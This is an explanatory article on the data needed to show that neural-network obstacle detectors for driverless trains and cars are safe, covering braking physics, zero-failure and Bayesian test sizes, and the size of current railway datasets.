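# Test and training data for proving that AI obstacle detection is safe

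## What an obstacle detector must do, and how it is trained and tested

Obstacle detection determines whether a person or object is in a vehicle's path or about to enter it. The driver or pilot of an ordinary train, car or aircraft does this by looking out of the window. A driverless vehicle needs a technical system to do it, and developers today usually build that system around a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from many adjustable numbers tuned on examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. Before the vehicle may run among the public, its maker has to convince an approval body that the detector is safe enough, and much of the difficulty concerns data.

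Mainline railways show the difficulty clearly because their engineers state safety requirements in numbers. Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles*, attribute over 83% of significant accidents on European railways to obstacles on the line and put the resulting deaths at almost 1,000 a year in the European Union. Most of these obstacles are people. Tagiew (2023), in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, estimates from European and German accident figures that roughly 70% of fatal accidents are collisions with a person and another 24% with a passenger car.

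### Sealed and open tracks

Driverless trains have existed for a long time. The railway industry ranks train automation on a scale called the grade of automation (GoA). At GoA 2, the train largely drives itself while a driver in the cab watches the line and remains responsible for safety. At GoA 3, an attendant is on board but nobody sits permanently in the cab. At GoA 4, the train runs without staff on board.

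Metros have run at GoA 4 for decades without solving the obstacle problem. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) points out that their designers can neglect unexpected obstacles because secured tracks and platform screen doors keep people and objects away from the trains. Rosić and colleagues name only one other setting where GoA 4 had succeeded, mining lines through uninhabited country. But *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (McMurray, 2026) reports that almost every US transit system still has an operator on board, with Honolulu's automated line an exception.

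Main lines run through open country and towns, and they cross roads. Most infrastructure managers in the European Union consider fencing all of these lines too expensive, according to Rosić and colleagues, and experience shows that fences do not keep out every obstacle. Posner and Dazer (2026), in *A System for Train Condition Monitoring and Structural Health Assessment*, still describe GoA 4 on the main line as limited, mainly by the strict safety requirements and the complexity of the open environment.

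### From sensor to brake

In the German project AutomatedTrain, which ran from July 2023 to September 2026 with about 42 million euros of federal money, a consortium led by the infrastructure company DB InfraGO fitted two trains with sensors and detection software. The project's handbook, Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), outlines how the parts of a detector fit together, and Tagiew breaks the detection task into finer steps.

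Detection starts with a frame, one image or sensor reading taken at one moment. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) deliver many frames a second. The neural network turns each frame into a list of candidate objects, each with a position and a score. The score, commonly between 0 and 1, expresses how closely the pattern in the frame resembles the objects in the training examples. The software then discards every candidate that scores below a fixed threshold.

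This leaves a list of objects, but most objects beside a railway, such as masts, signals, parked wagons and people waiting on platforms, are no reason to brake. The system therefore has to work out which space the train is about to pass through. Tagiew describes this space as a tube that follows the predicted route and includes the structure gauge (the outline that must stay clear around the track) plus a margin for pedestrians, which depends on speed because of the air stream around a moving train. AutomatedTrain locates the train on a digital map, which also helps the software classify fixed infrastructure correctly.

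Deciding whether an object lies inside the tube requires a good estimate of its distance, especially on curves. On a curve of 1,000 m radius, a 20 m error in the distance to an object 400 m ahead shifts its apparent position by about 4 m relative to the rails, enough to make a trespasser appear to be on the neighbouring track. Gleirscher and colleagues give this need to determine which track an obstacle is on as one reason why results from road vehicles do not apply directly to trains.

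If the object is in the tube or moving towards it, the system reacts. A train cannot swerve, but it can sound the horn and apply the emergency brake. AutomatedTrain's software can also inform the control centre. An encounter is the whole approach to one obstacle and is made up of many frames.

Long braking distances make all of this hard. Tagiew puts the braking distance of a railway vehicle at about five times that of a road vehicle. A train travelling at speed v with constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) and 0.7 m/s², that is about 800 m, and each second before the brakes take effect adds 33 m. A camera with 4,000 pixels across a 30-degree field of view covers 0.0075 degrees per pixel. At 800 m, a person half a metre wide spans about 0.036 degrees, or about 5 pixels. At 160 km/h, the braking distance grows to about 1,400 m, where the person spans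 fewer than 3 pixels. A longer lens enlarges the person but narrows the field of view, so the track leaves the picture sooner on a curve.

*Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (Hunter and colleagues, 2025) reports a practical check at half that distance. A standard detection network trained on a public German railway dataset produced no valid detection in images from the British main line, taken 400 m from green signals. The check was minimal and tested signals, not obstacles. It also doesn't show which of two possible causes explains the failure. A small target at that range occupies only a handful of pixels, and the British images differed from the German ones. Engineers call the second problem a domain gap, meaning that a detector performs worse on data unlike its training data.

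Human drivers do not detect obstacles 800 m away either. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) reports German field experiments in which drivers noticed a person at a median distance of 240 m by day and less than 60 m at night. At the speed and deceleration above, a train that begins to brake 240 m from a person is still travelling at about 100 km/h when it reaches them.

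Braking can still help when it starts too late to prevent a collision. Tagiew considers a train approaching a stranded car at 130 km/h, with a deceleration of 1 m/s². Detection at more than 652 m prevents the collision. Tagiew assumes the car's driver can hear the horn from at most 350 m away, and detection at that distance leaves the driver a little over 11 seconds to get out. Tagiew therefore proposes judging detectors for main lines by the distance at which they have detected a given percentage of obstacles, rather than by a yes-or-no count of detections.

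### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A detector can fail by reporting no obstacle when one is present (a miss, or false negative) or by reporting one that isn't there (a false alarm, or false positive). Gleirscher and colleagues put the miss at the top of their hazard analysis.

False alarms can also cause harm. On many mainline trains, emergency braking continues to a full stop once it has begun, which delays the traffic behind and can damage the vehicle. Tagiew cites a German proposal to accept at most 10⁻⁴ false emergency brakings per hour, or one in 10,000 hours of running. For a camera that delivers ten frames a second, that is one false braking in 360 million frames.

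The figure is so severe because the track is nearly always clear. Rosić and colleagues surveyed 68 Serbian train drivers with an average of 21.7 years in the job. They reported a total of 743 collisions and near misses of all kinds, or about one per driver every two years. Many of the counts were approximate, but no plausible correction would make obstacles common.

Lowering the detection threshold makes the system miss fewer obstacles but raise more false alarms. Suppose the network gives a distant person a score of 0.40 and, on another day, gives a patch of shadow between the rails 0.45. With the threshold at 0.50, the system misses the person. At 0.35, the train brakes for both the person and the shadow. No threshold can catch the person and ignore the shadow, because the shadow scores higher. That takes a better network, better sensors or evidence from more frames. Tagiew notes that,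 at the extremes, a system can report an obstacle all the time or never. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

Tagiew goes further and calls avoiding false stops the primary goal and timely detection the secondary one. This order is odd for a safety function, but easier to accept as a description of where the computational difficulty lies, given 360 million frames.

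### Examples in place of a specification

Conventional safety software starts from a specification, such as "if the train exceeds the permitted speed by 5 km/h, apply the brake", and a colleague can check the engineer's code against it. "Detect any obstacle" is too broad to check code against in this way. Tagiew's list of possible obstacles includes pedestrians, cars, large animals, trees, rocks, floods, fires, misplaced drag shoes (braking wedges that staff lay on the rail) and objects hanging from the overhead line.

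Existing rulebooks also do not settle what counts as an obstacle. Rosić and colleagues found significant differences between European countries in the procedures for animals on the line, and British drivers have to respond to leaves on the track and report them, while drivers in many other countries do not. Even with an agreed list, somebody would still have to do the harder task of specifying what each item looks like as an array of pixels, including at dusk, in fog, or half hidden behind a mast. Gleirscher and colleagues describe the variety of concrete obstacles as infinite.

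The system could instead be required to confirm that the tube is empty. This helps at short range, where lidar can measure solid objects without identifying them. But lidar's usual range is well short of mainline stopping distances, and the software would still have to distinguish a boulder from a tuft of grass.

So developers collect examples, which partly replace the specification. People label the persons and objects in recorded frames, and these labels, called the ground truth, are treated as the correct answers. During training, software runs the network on a labelled frame, compares the output with the label, shifts the network's adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over the whole training set. Nobody writes down what a person on a track looks like. If the training set contains no people lying down, or no wheelchairs, the gap is like a missing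 line in a specification, except that the network may still detect them. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the safety of the function depends on the choice of data as well as on the software.

Developers keep two further sets of labelled examples apart from the training set. They use the validation set to decide which version of the network to keep, when to stop training and where to put the threshold. They keep the test set out of development and use it only to estimate performance. The separation matters because a network can do very well on its training frames by memorising them, and because people who keep adjusting a detector against the same examples slowly fit it to the peculiarities of those examples. A test set that developers have adjusted the detector to several times has become a validation set.

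### How safe, and under which conditions

Tagiew and Balaji state that no computer vision system will be 100% accurate in an unpredictable environment. Approval therefore depends on how often and where the system may fail. The stated conditions of use (route, speed, weather, light) form the operational design domain. Hunter and colleagues would define these conditions separately for each route, because a railway line changes little from day to day and human drivers also have to learn a route before they drive it.

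A narrow domain can make the task far easier. AutomatedTrain's driverless runs took place at a test centre, between a siding and a platform, at no more than 40 km/h. With the deceleration used above, a train stops from that speed in less than 90 m, and at that distance the half-metre person fills more than 40 pixels. On the public network in Stuttgart, the project ran its other detector only in shadow mode, where the software processed live sensor data but had no control over the train. In Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, the company's head of rail infrastructure says the project demonstrates that fully automated driving in open rail systems is feasible. That is a fair conclusion for slow movements between depot and platform, but the runs do not show whether the system could detect a person at 800 m.

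The tolerable hazard rate is the highest rate of dangerous failures per hour that the approval process accepts. Gleirscher and colleagues use 10⁻⁷ per hour for obstacle detection on freight trains. Railway standards assign ranges of these rates to safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, with stricter development rules at each higher level. A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour corresponds to SIL 3. These rules were developed for conventional software, and the survey *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) lists lack of certification as a major barrier to using neural networks in safety-critical railway equipment. Finally, the maker presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

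Developers use training data to build the detector and test data to measure how well it works. The amount of training data they need depends on how varied the operational design domain is and how efficiently the network learns. A better network design, or pretraining on road images, may reduce it considerably. The amount of test data depends on the tolerable hazard rate and the confidence level, which is one minus the largest chance that a system exceeding that rate would pass the test.

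Tagiew and Balaji write that performance targets decide the size of the training, validation and test sets. Developers can calculate the size of the test set from the target, but they mostly find the size of the training set by trial and error. A detector trained on ten thousand frames and one trained on ten million need test sets of the same size if they have to meet the same target. If the target becomes ten times stricter, the test set must grow about tenfold, even for a detector that already meets the stricter target and needs no more training.

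## How much failure-free testing a safety target demands

A detector that misses too many obstacles can still pass a short test by luck. The zero-failure rule gives the length of test that makes such luck unlikely. Suppose the detector misses an obstacle with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. It then gets through n trials without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tester wants this probability to be no more than α, n has to be at least ln(α)/ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

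n ≈ −ln(α)/p

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is 3.0, so the tester needs 3/p trials without a miss. If the detector may miss one obstacle in 1,000, that means 3,000 trials. The number rises to 4.6/p at 99% confidence and 9.2/p at 99.99%. Raising confidence from 95% to 99.99% therefore about triples the number of trials, while making the target ten times stricter multiplies it by ten. If p is a rate per hour or per kilometre, the formula gives n in hours or kilometres.

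ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without any component failing, uses the same formula. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that the standard prescribes no confidence level and uses 67% in its example. At 67%, only 1.1/p trials are needed, but a system exactly at the acceptable limit has a one in three chance of passing.

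A 95% confidence level means that an unsafe detector has at most a 5% chance of passing, not that a detector that passes is 95% likely to be safe. If a maker submitted only unsafe detectors, every one that passed would be unsafe.

### When the detector fails during the test

The zero-failure test also often fails detectors that are better than required. A detector that misses obstacles at half the permitted rate passes a test at 95% confidence only 22% of the time, and one that is ten times better than required passes 74% of the time. Permitting some misses makes the test fairer but longer. At 95% confidence, the test takes 4.7/p trials if one miss is permitted, 6.3/p if two are and 17/p if ten are. At these lengths, a detector that misses at exactly the permitted rate, p, has only a 5% chance of passing. With ten permitted misses, the detector that is twice as good as required passes about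 76% of the time, but the test is nearly six times as long as the zero-failure test.

The tester has to fix the permitted number of misses before starting. Suppose the plan was 3/p trials with no miss, one miss occurs, and the tester extends the test to 4.7/p trials, passing the detector if it misses no more. A detector exactly at the limit can now pass at either point, which raises its total chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Each further extension raises it again. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a failed test of this kind. Some sequential tests do let the tester check the results after every failure and continue. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, the best-known of these can pass a detector that never fails sooner than the zero-failure test only if the tester accepts that even sufficiently good systems will fail it about 92% of the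 time.

After a dangerous miss, the developers will usually want to repair the detector, and the count of failure-free hours then starts again. The earlier hours do not simply carry over because a repair can introduce a new fault. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) see only one way to gain confidence that it has not, which is to run the software for a long time without a failure. This risk is serious for a neural network, since retraining it on the missed obstacle changes adjustable numbers throughout the network and may change its response to other obstacles.

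Repeated testing and repair also bring diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers removed a fault after each failure. After 40 failures, the estimated mean time to the next one was 289 time units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the mean had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times the new mean. Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures, which leaves those that rarely cause them. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

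### A freight train in hours and in encounters

Gleirscher and colleagues justify their freight-train target of 10⁻⁷ per hour by saying that a freight train's collision with an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train's. This is true of the people on board, but most of the people killed are on the track, and a freight train is no less dangerous to them.

At 95% confidence, the zero-failure rule requires 30 million hours without a missed obstacle to demonstrate this target. With the software unchanged throughout, one train running day and night would need about 3,400 years, and a hundred trains would need 34 years. If the approval body accepted a target of 10⁻⁶ per hour, one train would still need 340 years. Gleirscher and colleagues cite a German research project, ATO-RISK, that treats SIL 3 as the strictest level necessary and describes conditions in which a lower level might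 be enough.

Engineers knew of this difficulty long before neural networks. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, has a table of the failure-free hours that each level requires. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the table is in a non-binding, informative annex, and that the standard acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

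Nearly all of the 30 million hours would be spent observing clear track, where a miss is impossible, so it is more efficient to count encounters. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that two encounters that could lead to a dangerous miss occur every 24 hours. Dividing 10⁻⁷ per hour by 2/24 per hour gives a permitted miss probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter. The zero-failure rule then requires about 2.5 million independent encounters, though it is difficult to define what makes two encounters independent.

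If the tester waits for encounters in normal service, 2.5 million of them take the same 3,400 years. The tester saves time only by producing encounters faster than they occur naturally. At one every ten minutes, day and night, the test would take about 48 years on one track. The saving in images is larger. At 80 km/h, 30 million hours cover 2.4 billion km, which is 240 billion frames if the tester keeps one every 10 m. If each encounter covers the last 400 m before the obstacle, 2.5 million encounters produce 100 million frames.

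The result depends heavily on the assumption of two events a day. Gleirscher and colleagues state this figure without deriving it, and it includes both obstacles and degraded sensor data, for example from dense fog. If a train met an obstacle only once in 1,000 hours, the detector could miss one in 10,000, and 30,000 encounters would be enough. The tester would then have to prove that obstacles are that rare. ISO 21448 describes this approach, in which the tester separately estimates how often the dangerous situation arises and how often the system fails in it. Each estimate could be wrong, and the two chances of error add up. If obstacles are ten times as frequent as estimated, the hazard rate is also ten times as high.

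Gleirscher and colleagues consider plain sampling unsuitable for very small probabilities because it needs too many samples. They propose dividing obstacle images into classes whose members the network treats alike, then drawing images at random from a large database until every known class has appeared and an overlooked class would very probably have appeared too. This helps to find unknown kinds of obstacle, but the zero-failure rule still applies. If the overlooked kind makes up a share p of all obstacles, n random draws contain none of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so finding it with 95% confidence again takes about 3/p draws. Gleirscher and colleagues' own design needs far fewer draws because it combines several detection channels, each of which is allowed to miss a few per cent of obstacles.

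### Cars compared with human drivers

Road traffic has no agreed hourly target like the railway's, so researchers usually compare automated cars with human drivers. The best-known calculation, in Kalra and Paddock's RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (2016), starts from the American rates for 2013 of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives distances in millions of miles and, in brackets, the time a fleet of 100 cars would need to cover them at 25 mph around the clock.

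| What the test should show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 (12.5 years) | 3.9 (2 months) | 1.6 (1 month) |
| Actual rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8,800 (400 years) | 125 (5.7 years) | 51 (2.3 years) |
| Rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11,000 (500 years) | 161 (7.3 years) | 65 (3 years) |

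The first row applies the zero-failure rule, dividing 3.0 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. The second is much larger because the precision of an estimated rate depends on the number of events observed. An estimate to within 20% needs (1.96/0.2)², or 96, events, so about 96 people would die during the test. In the third row, the tester has to distinguish 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles from 1.09, and the mileage gives an 80% chance of doing so. For cars that are only 5% safer than human drivers, the required mileage rises to 215 billion.

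Kalra and Paddock call even these results optimistic because the calculations treat the human death rate as exactly known. That rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and could fall further during the test. They conclude that test driving alone cannot prove safety before release, and recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

The required mileages still hold, but the years needed to drive them depend on the size of the fleet. In 2016 no known fleet had 100 cars. Ten thousand cars would cover 275 million miles in six or seven weeks, but a company with that many cars on the road has normally released them already. Injuries and crashes are common enough to measure in much less driving, but their rates are only partial evidence of safety, because a car could have fewer minor crashes than a human driver and still fail to detect the rare pedestrian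 on an unlit road.

### The same calculation in labelled frames

A mileage must still be converted into a number of images to label. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimated this number for cars in Germany by multiplying several factors, each with a low and a high case.

| Factor | Low case | High case | Frames so far | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
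| Distance per death with human drivers | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km | | 2019 statistics; the tenfold margin in the high case is a choice |
| Distance per labelled frame | 10 m | 1 m | 25 billion to 2.5 trillion | Choice |
| Statistical confidence | 95% (× 3.0) | 99.99% (× 9.2) | 75 billion to 23 trillion | Zero-failure rule, with a chosen level |
| Safety gain over human drivers | × 10 | × 100 | 750 billion to 2,300 trillion | Choice |
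| Share of the permitted risk left to perception | 1/2 (× 2) | 1/10 (× 10) | 1.5 trillion to 23,000 trillion | Choice |

The calculation starts from the German road death rate of 4.0 per billion km, or one death per 250 million km. The distance per death caused by a driver is longer, because some accidents kill several people and many of those killed did not cause the accident. Gottschalk and colleagues allow for this with a factor of 10 in the high case, which they do not claim to have measured.

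A camera delivers 20 to 30 frames a second, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so labelling all of them would add little. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that frames are closely related when the car has moved less than 1 m between them, and only weakly related after 10 m. They don't exclude frames just because nothing dangerous seems to be happening. Fatal accidents with driver-assistance systems have begun in situations that a person would have thought harmless, and nobody has shown how to identify the safe frames beforehand. This objection to excluding frames is weaker in a staged test, because the tester knows where the obstacle is.

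The demand that automated cars be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers is an assumption about what the public expects, and Gottschalk and colleagues say they have no deeper ethical or scientific justification for it. Even a hundredfold improvement, they note, would leave about 30 deaths a year in Germany, compared with about 4 from lightning. The last factor leaves perception only part of the permitted risk, because cars also kill people for reasons unrelated to perception, such as a bad decision or a burst tyre.

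The high result is about 15,000 times the low one. Only a factor of 3 in this range comes from the confidence level, and the rest comes from choices that the paper describes as ad hoc. The method remains impractical even with generous choices. If matching human drivers is enough and perception may use up all the permitted risk, the low case still requires 75 billion labelled frames.

Gottschalk and colleagues assume that each frame takes 5 to 90 minutes of human work, paid at between €9.19 (the German minimum wage in 2019) and €15 an hour. A frame therefore costs between about €0.78 and €22.50. The low total is €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. The high total is €51,800 trillion in the paper's text, but its table and the multiplication both give ten times that. Labelling software may well have made these costs outdated. If the cost per frame fell a thousandfold,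 the low total would be about a billion euros, which a large industry could afford. But somebody would then have to show that the labelling software does not miss the same people as the detector.

Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that direct, assumption-free statistical proof is largely infeasible. They add that this does not settle whether automated cars are safer than human drivers, and they believe the cars could be, at least in the long run. The number of frames needed would fall by a factor of about 100 if the test counted injuries instead of deaths, and by far more if the car had two detection channels with truly independent errors.

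### Using evidence from before the test

The zero-failure rule leaves out what the assessor knew before the test. A Bayesian assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. The updated distribution gives the probability that the failure rate is below the target. Many people mistake the classical confidence level for this probability.

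The Bayesian method does not shorten the test by itself. If the assessor starts with a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, the probability that the rate is below p after t failure-free hours is 1 − e^(−pt). This reaches 95% at t = 3/p, as before. With this prior, the system has a one-half chance of running another t hours without a failure. Another common prior, Jeffreys' prior, reduces the requirement by more than a third, to 1.9/p, without any new knowledge about the system. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted method for building a better-informed one.

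Less testing is justified only when there is real evidence from other sources, such as a careful design process, checks of the software or experience with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini examined whether such evidence is enough for requirements like the one in civil aviation, fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. They don't consider that requirement excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it still has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They concluded that combining different kinds of evidence lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not as high as such systems require. Sifakis (2026) likewise writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee failure rates of about 10⁻⁸ per hour.

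Few assessors could honestly write down a complete prior distribution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask the assessor for much less, mainly a probability θ that the system already meets a stricter engineering goal ε. Many distributions fit this statement, and the method picks the one that gives the least favourable result. For a test without failures, this worst case puts a probability of θ on the system being exactly as good as ε and the remainder on its being only just worse than the target p. The number of failure-free miles needed for a final confidence c is then approximately

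n ≈ [ln(c/(1 − c)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))]/(p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to Kalra and Paddock's first question, with an engineering goal 100 times better than human drivers. An assessor who is only 10% sure beforehand that the car meets this goal needs 476 million miles without a death. One who is 50% sure needs 273 million, almost the classical figure of 275 million, and one who is 90% sure needs 69 million. An assessor who is 95% sure needs none, because they already have the confidence that the test was supposed to provide.

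For the freight train, a 90% belief that the detector is 100 times better than required would cut the test from 30 million hours (3,400 years) to about 7.5 million hours (about 860 years), which is still far too long to be practical.

The advantage disappears once there are failures. Zhao and colleagues calculate that after one death, an assessor with the 90% prior needs 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, whereas one with a flat prior needs 1.15 billion. In their example with 43 deaths, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles and the classical method requires 5 billion.

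The argument therefore depends on how the assessor justifies the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem that does not use machine learning, such as a monitor that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify one by conventional methods. The assessor would start from the share of similar subsystems, verified in a similar way, that later proved free of dangerous faults, and would lower it somewhat out of caution. Failure-free simulation could strengthen the justification.

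This reasoning suits a monitor for brakes or computer faults better than obstacle detection. A simple monitor can stop the train when a camera fails, but if the camera works and the network misses a person, the monitor must itself detect that person. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) also distinguishes protection software that may contain no faults from driving software, which relies on imperfect machine learning and cannot be expected to be fault-free. A 90% prior can often be justified for simple protection equipment, but not so far for a neural network that detects obstacles on a mainline railway.

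Zhao and colleagues also consider what happens when the developers replace the tested version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim under the 90% prior. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million, and at 80% another 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. More miles are needed because the 90% prior applied to the old version, and the assessor has only the weaker belief that the new one is no worse. The same calculation applies to moving an unchanged car to another city. An approval body that has to judge a new version of a detector every few months would need very good grounds for believing that retraining never makes it worse.

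The records also have to be detailed enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that if a log records a yes-or-no classifier's errors without distinguishing misses from false alarms, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### Other proposals for a shorter test

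Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten methods, including Bayesian statistics and sequential testing, for reducing the test driving that ISO 21448 implies. They found that none is both fully worked out and widely accepted, and that none can completely replace driving on real roads. This negative result is more credible because the car supplier Continental, which would benefit from shorter tests, funded the work.

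The easiest way to shorten the test is to lower the confidence level, which they regard as possible negligence unless there is a good reason for it. A better-founded approach is to account for failures that cause no harm. If only one missed obstacle in five led to an injury, the detector could miss five times as many obstacles for the same injury rate, and the test could be one-fifth as long. The one-in-five figure would need evidence, however, and it may change with the system. For example, a train that brakes late for many obstacles will hit some of them at a lower speed than a train that does not detect them at all.

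Extreme value analysis estimates a failure rate from near misses. The tester measures how close the system came to failing in each encounter, then fits a curve to the worst results and extends it to the point of failure. Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung and colleagues used this method to predict collision rates from ordinary driving data. The predictions agreed with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than a zero-failure test, but they depended strongly on the measure of closeness. For a train, the measure could be the distance at which the detector first reports the obstacle. This might work well for people whom the network recognises late because they are far away or poorly lit. It is less convincing for a kind of obstacle that the network never recognises, because detection distances would not shorten gradually before such a failure. Littlewood and Strigini had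 already warned that engineers cannot assume a gradual change from success to failure in software, because software failures come from particular combinations of events and not from excessive stress.

Testers can also choose difficult routes, where failures are more frequent, and correct the result because normal routes are easier. The correction requires knowing how often each difficult condition occurs in normal service, and collecting that information takes much of the driving that the method was meant to save. Betschinske and colleagues found no published case that justified a specific reduction in test driving by this method. They found similar gaps for replaying old recordings through new software and for testing a catalogue of scenarios.

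Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to spread the test over the first years of service. The operator starts with a few vehicles and adds more as failure-free driving accumulates. At each stage, the conservative Bayesian method gives a lower limit for the probability that the fleet will complete the next period without a failure. The fleet stays small while that limit is low, which keeps the total risk down. But the first vehicles still carry passengers or meet pedestrians before the evidence exists, so the approval body has to base its first permission on something else.

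## Recorded training data: how much is needed and how much exists

Developers have no equivalent of the zero-failure rule for calculating how much training data they need. They need a lot because a detector must recognise people in any pose, at any distance, in any light and weather and against any background, and the number of combinations multiplies with each of these factors.

*D7.4* (Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues, 2025) describes how R2DATO, a European research project on automated trains, labels people. Annotators can mark a person as upright, sitting or lying, as a baby, child or adult, and as using a white cane, a walking aid or neither, and can choose one of four levels for how much of the person is hidden. These labels give 108 combinations. Including five distances, three light levels and four kinds of weather raises the number to 6,480, without counting clothing or background.

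Some combinations are much harder than others. *OSDaR23* (Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues, 2023) lists the median distances at which train drivers noticed various objects. By day, the distance for an object of 0.4 m² was more than 750 m at 30% contrast with the background, but only 240 m at 8%. At night, it was 60 m even at 30% contrast. Contrast and light affect cameras too, so a thousand pictures of people in orange jackets at noon would do little to train a detector to recognise a person in a dark coat at dusk.

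A network doesn't need an example of every combination. One that detects standing people in the rain and sitting people in dry weather will often detect sitting people in the rain. But its developers cannot tell in advance which missing combinations it will handle.

### Diminishing returns

In many machine-learning tasks, error falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data:

E = a × N^(−b)

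Here N is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants that depend on the task and the network. Suppose b is 0.3 and a detector misses 10% of the people in its validation images. Doubling the training set multiplies the error by 2^(−0.3), or 0.81, which leaves 8.1%. A second doubling leaves 6.6%. Halving the original error takes about ten times the data, and reaching 1% takes about 2,150 times. If b is 0.2, reaching 1% takes 100,000 times the data.

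These exponents are illustrations. To measure b for railway obstacles, developers would have to train the same detector on, say, an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of a dataset, and test each version on the same images. The two railway experiments described below compare detectors only before and after railway training, which is not enough to determine the curve.

The formula also assumes that the new examples are as varied as the old ones. Doubling a dataset by filming the same platform for twice as long helps far less than filming in twice as many places.

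### What the datasets contain

Railway datasets are far smaller than road datasets. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) lists a road dataset with about 1,700 hours of driving, which the chipmaker NVIDIA released in 2025. The Deutsche Bahn dataset in *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues, 2026) has over seven million annotations but lasts 88.2 minutes, less than a thousandth as long. The table also uses figures from *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026), which compares the public railway datasets.

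| Dataset | Material | Scenes and places |
|---|---|---|
| RailSem19 (rail, 2019) | 8,500 images from 530 videos | Trains and trams in 38 countries |
| OSDaR23 (rail, 2023) | 204,091 annotations in 1,534 multi-sensor frames, about 2.6 minutes | 45 sequences in Hamburg |
| RailGoerl24 (rail, 2025) | 33,853 annotations in 12,205 images | 61 scenes at one German test centre |
| OSDaR26 (rail, 2026) | 15,646 multi-sensor frames, about 29 minutes | 77 sequences, including rural lines |
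| Deutsche Bahn (rail, 2026) | 7,052,055 annotations, 88.2 minutes | 263 sequences in Hamburg and Berlin |
| nuScenes (road, 2020) | Labels for 23 classes of object | 1,000 scenes in Boston and Singapore |
| NVIDIA (road, 2025) | About 1,700 hours | 300,000 scenes in Europe and the US |
| TruckDrive (road, 2026) | Labels for 9 classes of object | 3,828 scenes on US highways |

The comparison with NVIDIA's dataset is not quite fair, because the dataset had no object labels when Kroth and colleagues examined it. Raw road footage is plentiful, but labels are expensive for road data too.

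The number of annotations is a poor measure of variety. In OSDaR23, one annotation marks one object in one sensor at one moment, and each multi-sensor frame combines nine camera images, a lidar scan and a radar image. A passenger who stands on a platform for ten seconds in view of three sensors, each recording ten frames a second, is annotated 300 times. Bätz and colleagues estimate that the train travelled only about 426 m in total in OSDaR23.

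A count of distinct objects is more informative. Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues (2026) report in *D7.6* that the 480 images in Deutsche Bahn's part of a small open dataset from R2DATO show 93 different people, one bicycle and one pram.

Other datasets also contain less usable data than their image counts suggest. FRSign has 105,352 images of French signals, but Bätz and colleagues consider its effective size much smaller because so many frames are nearly the same. They leave RAWPED, a railway pedestrian dataset with 22,302 labelled images, out of their comparison because its labels are systematically incomplete. This is a serious fault in training data because if an annotator overlooks a person, training pushes the network towards treating that person as background.

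RailSem19 has the widest geographical range, but its annotators marked only a few objects in each image apart from the rails. RailGoerl24 shows people and bicycles in dangerous positions, but actors staged all of these scenes at the same site. None of the railway datasets in the table combines many places with many labelled people on the track.

### Rare objects

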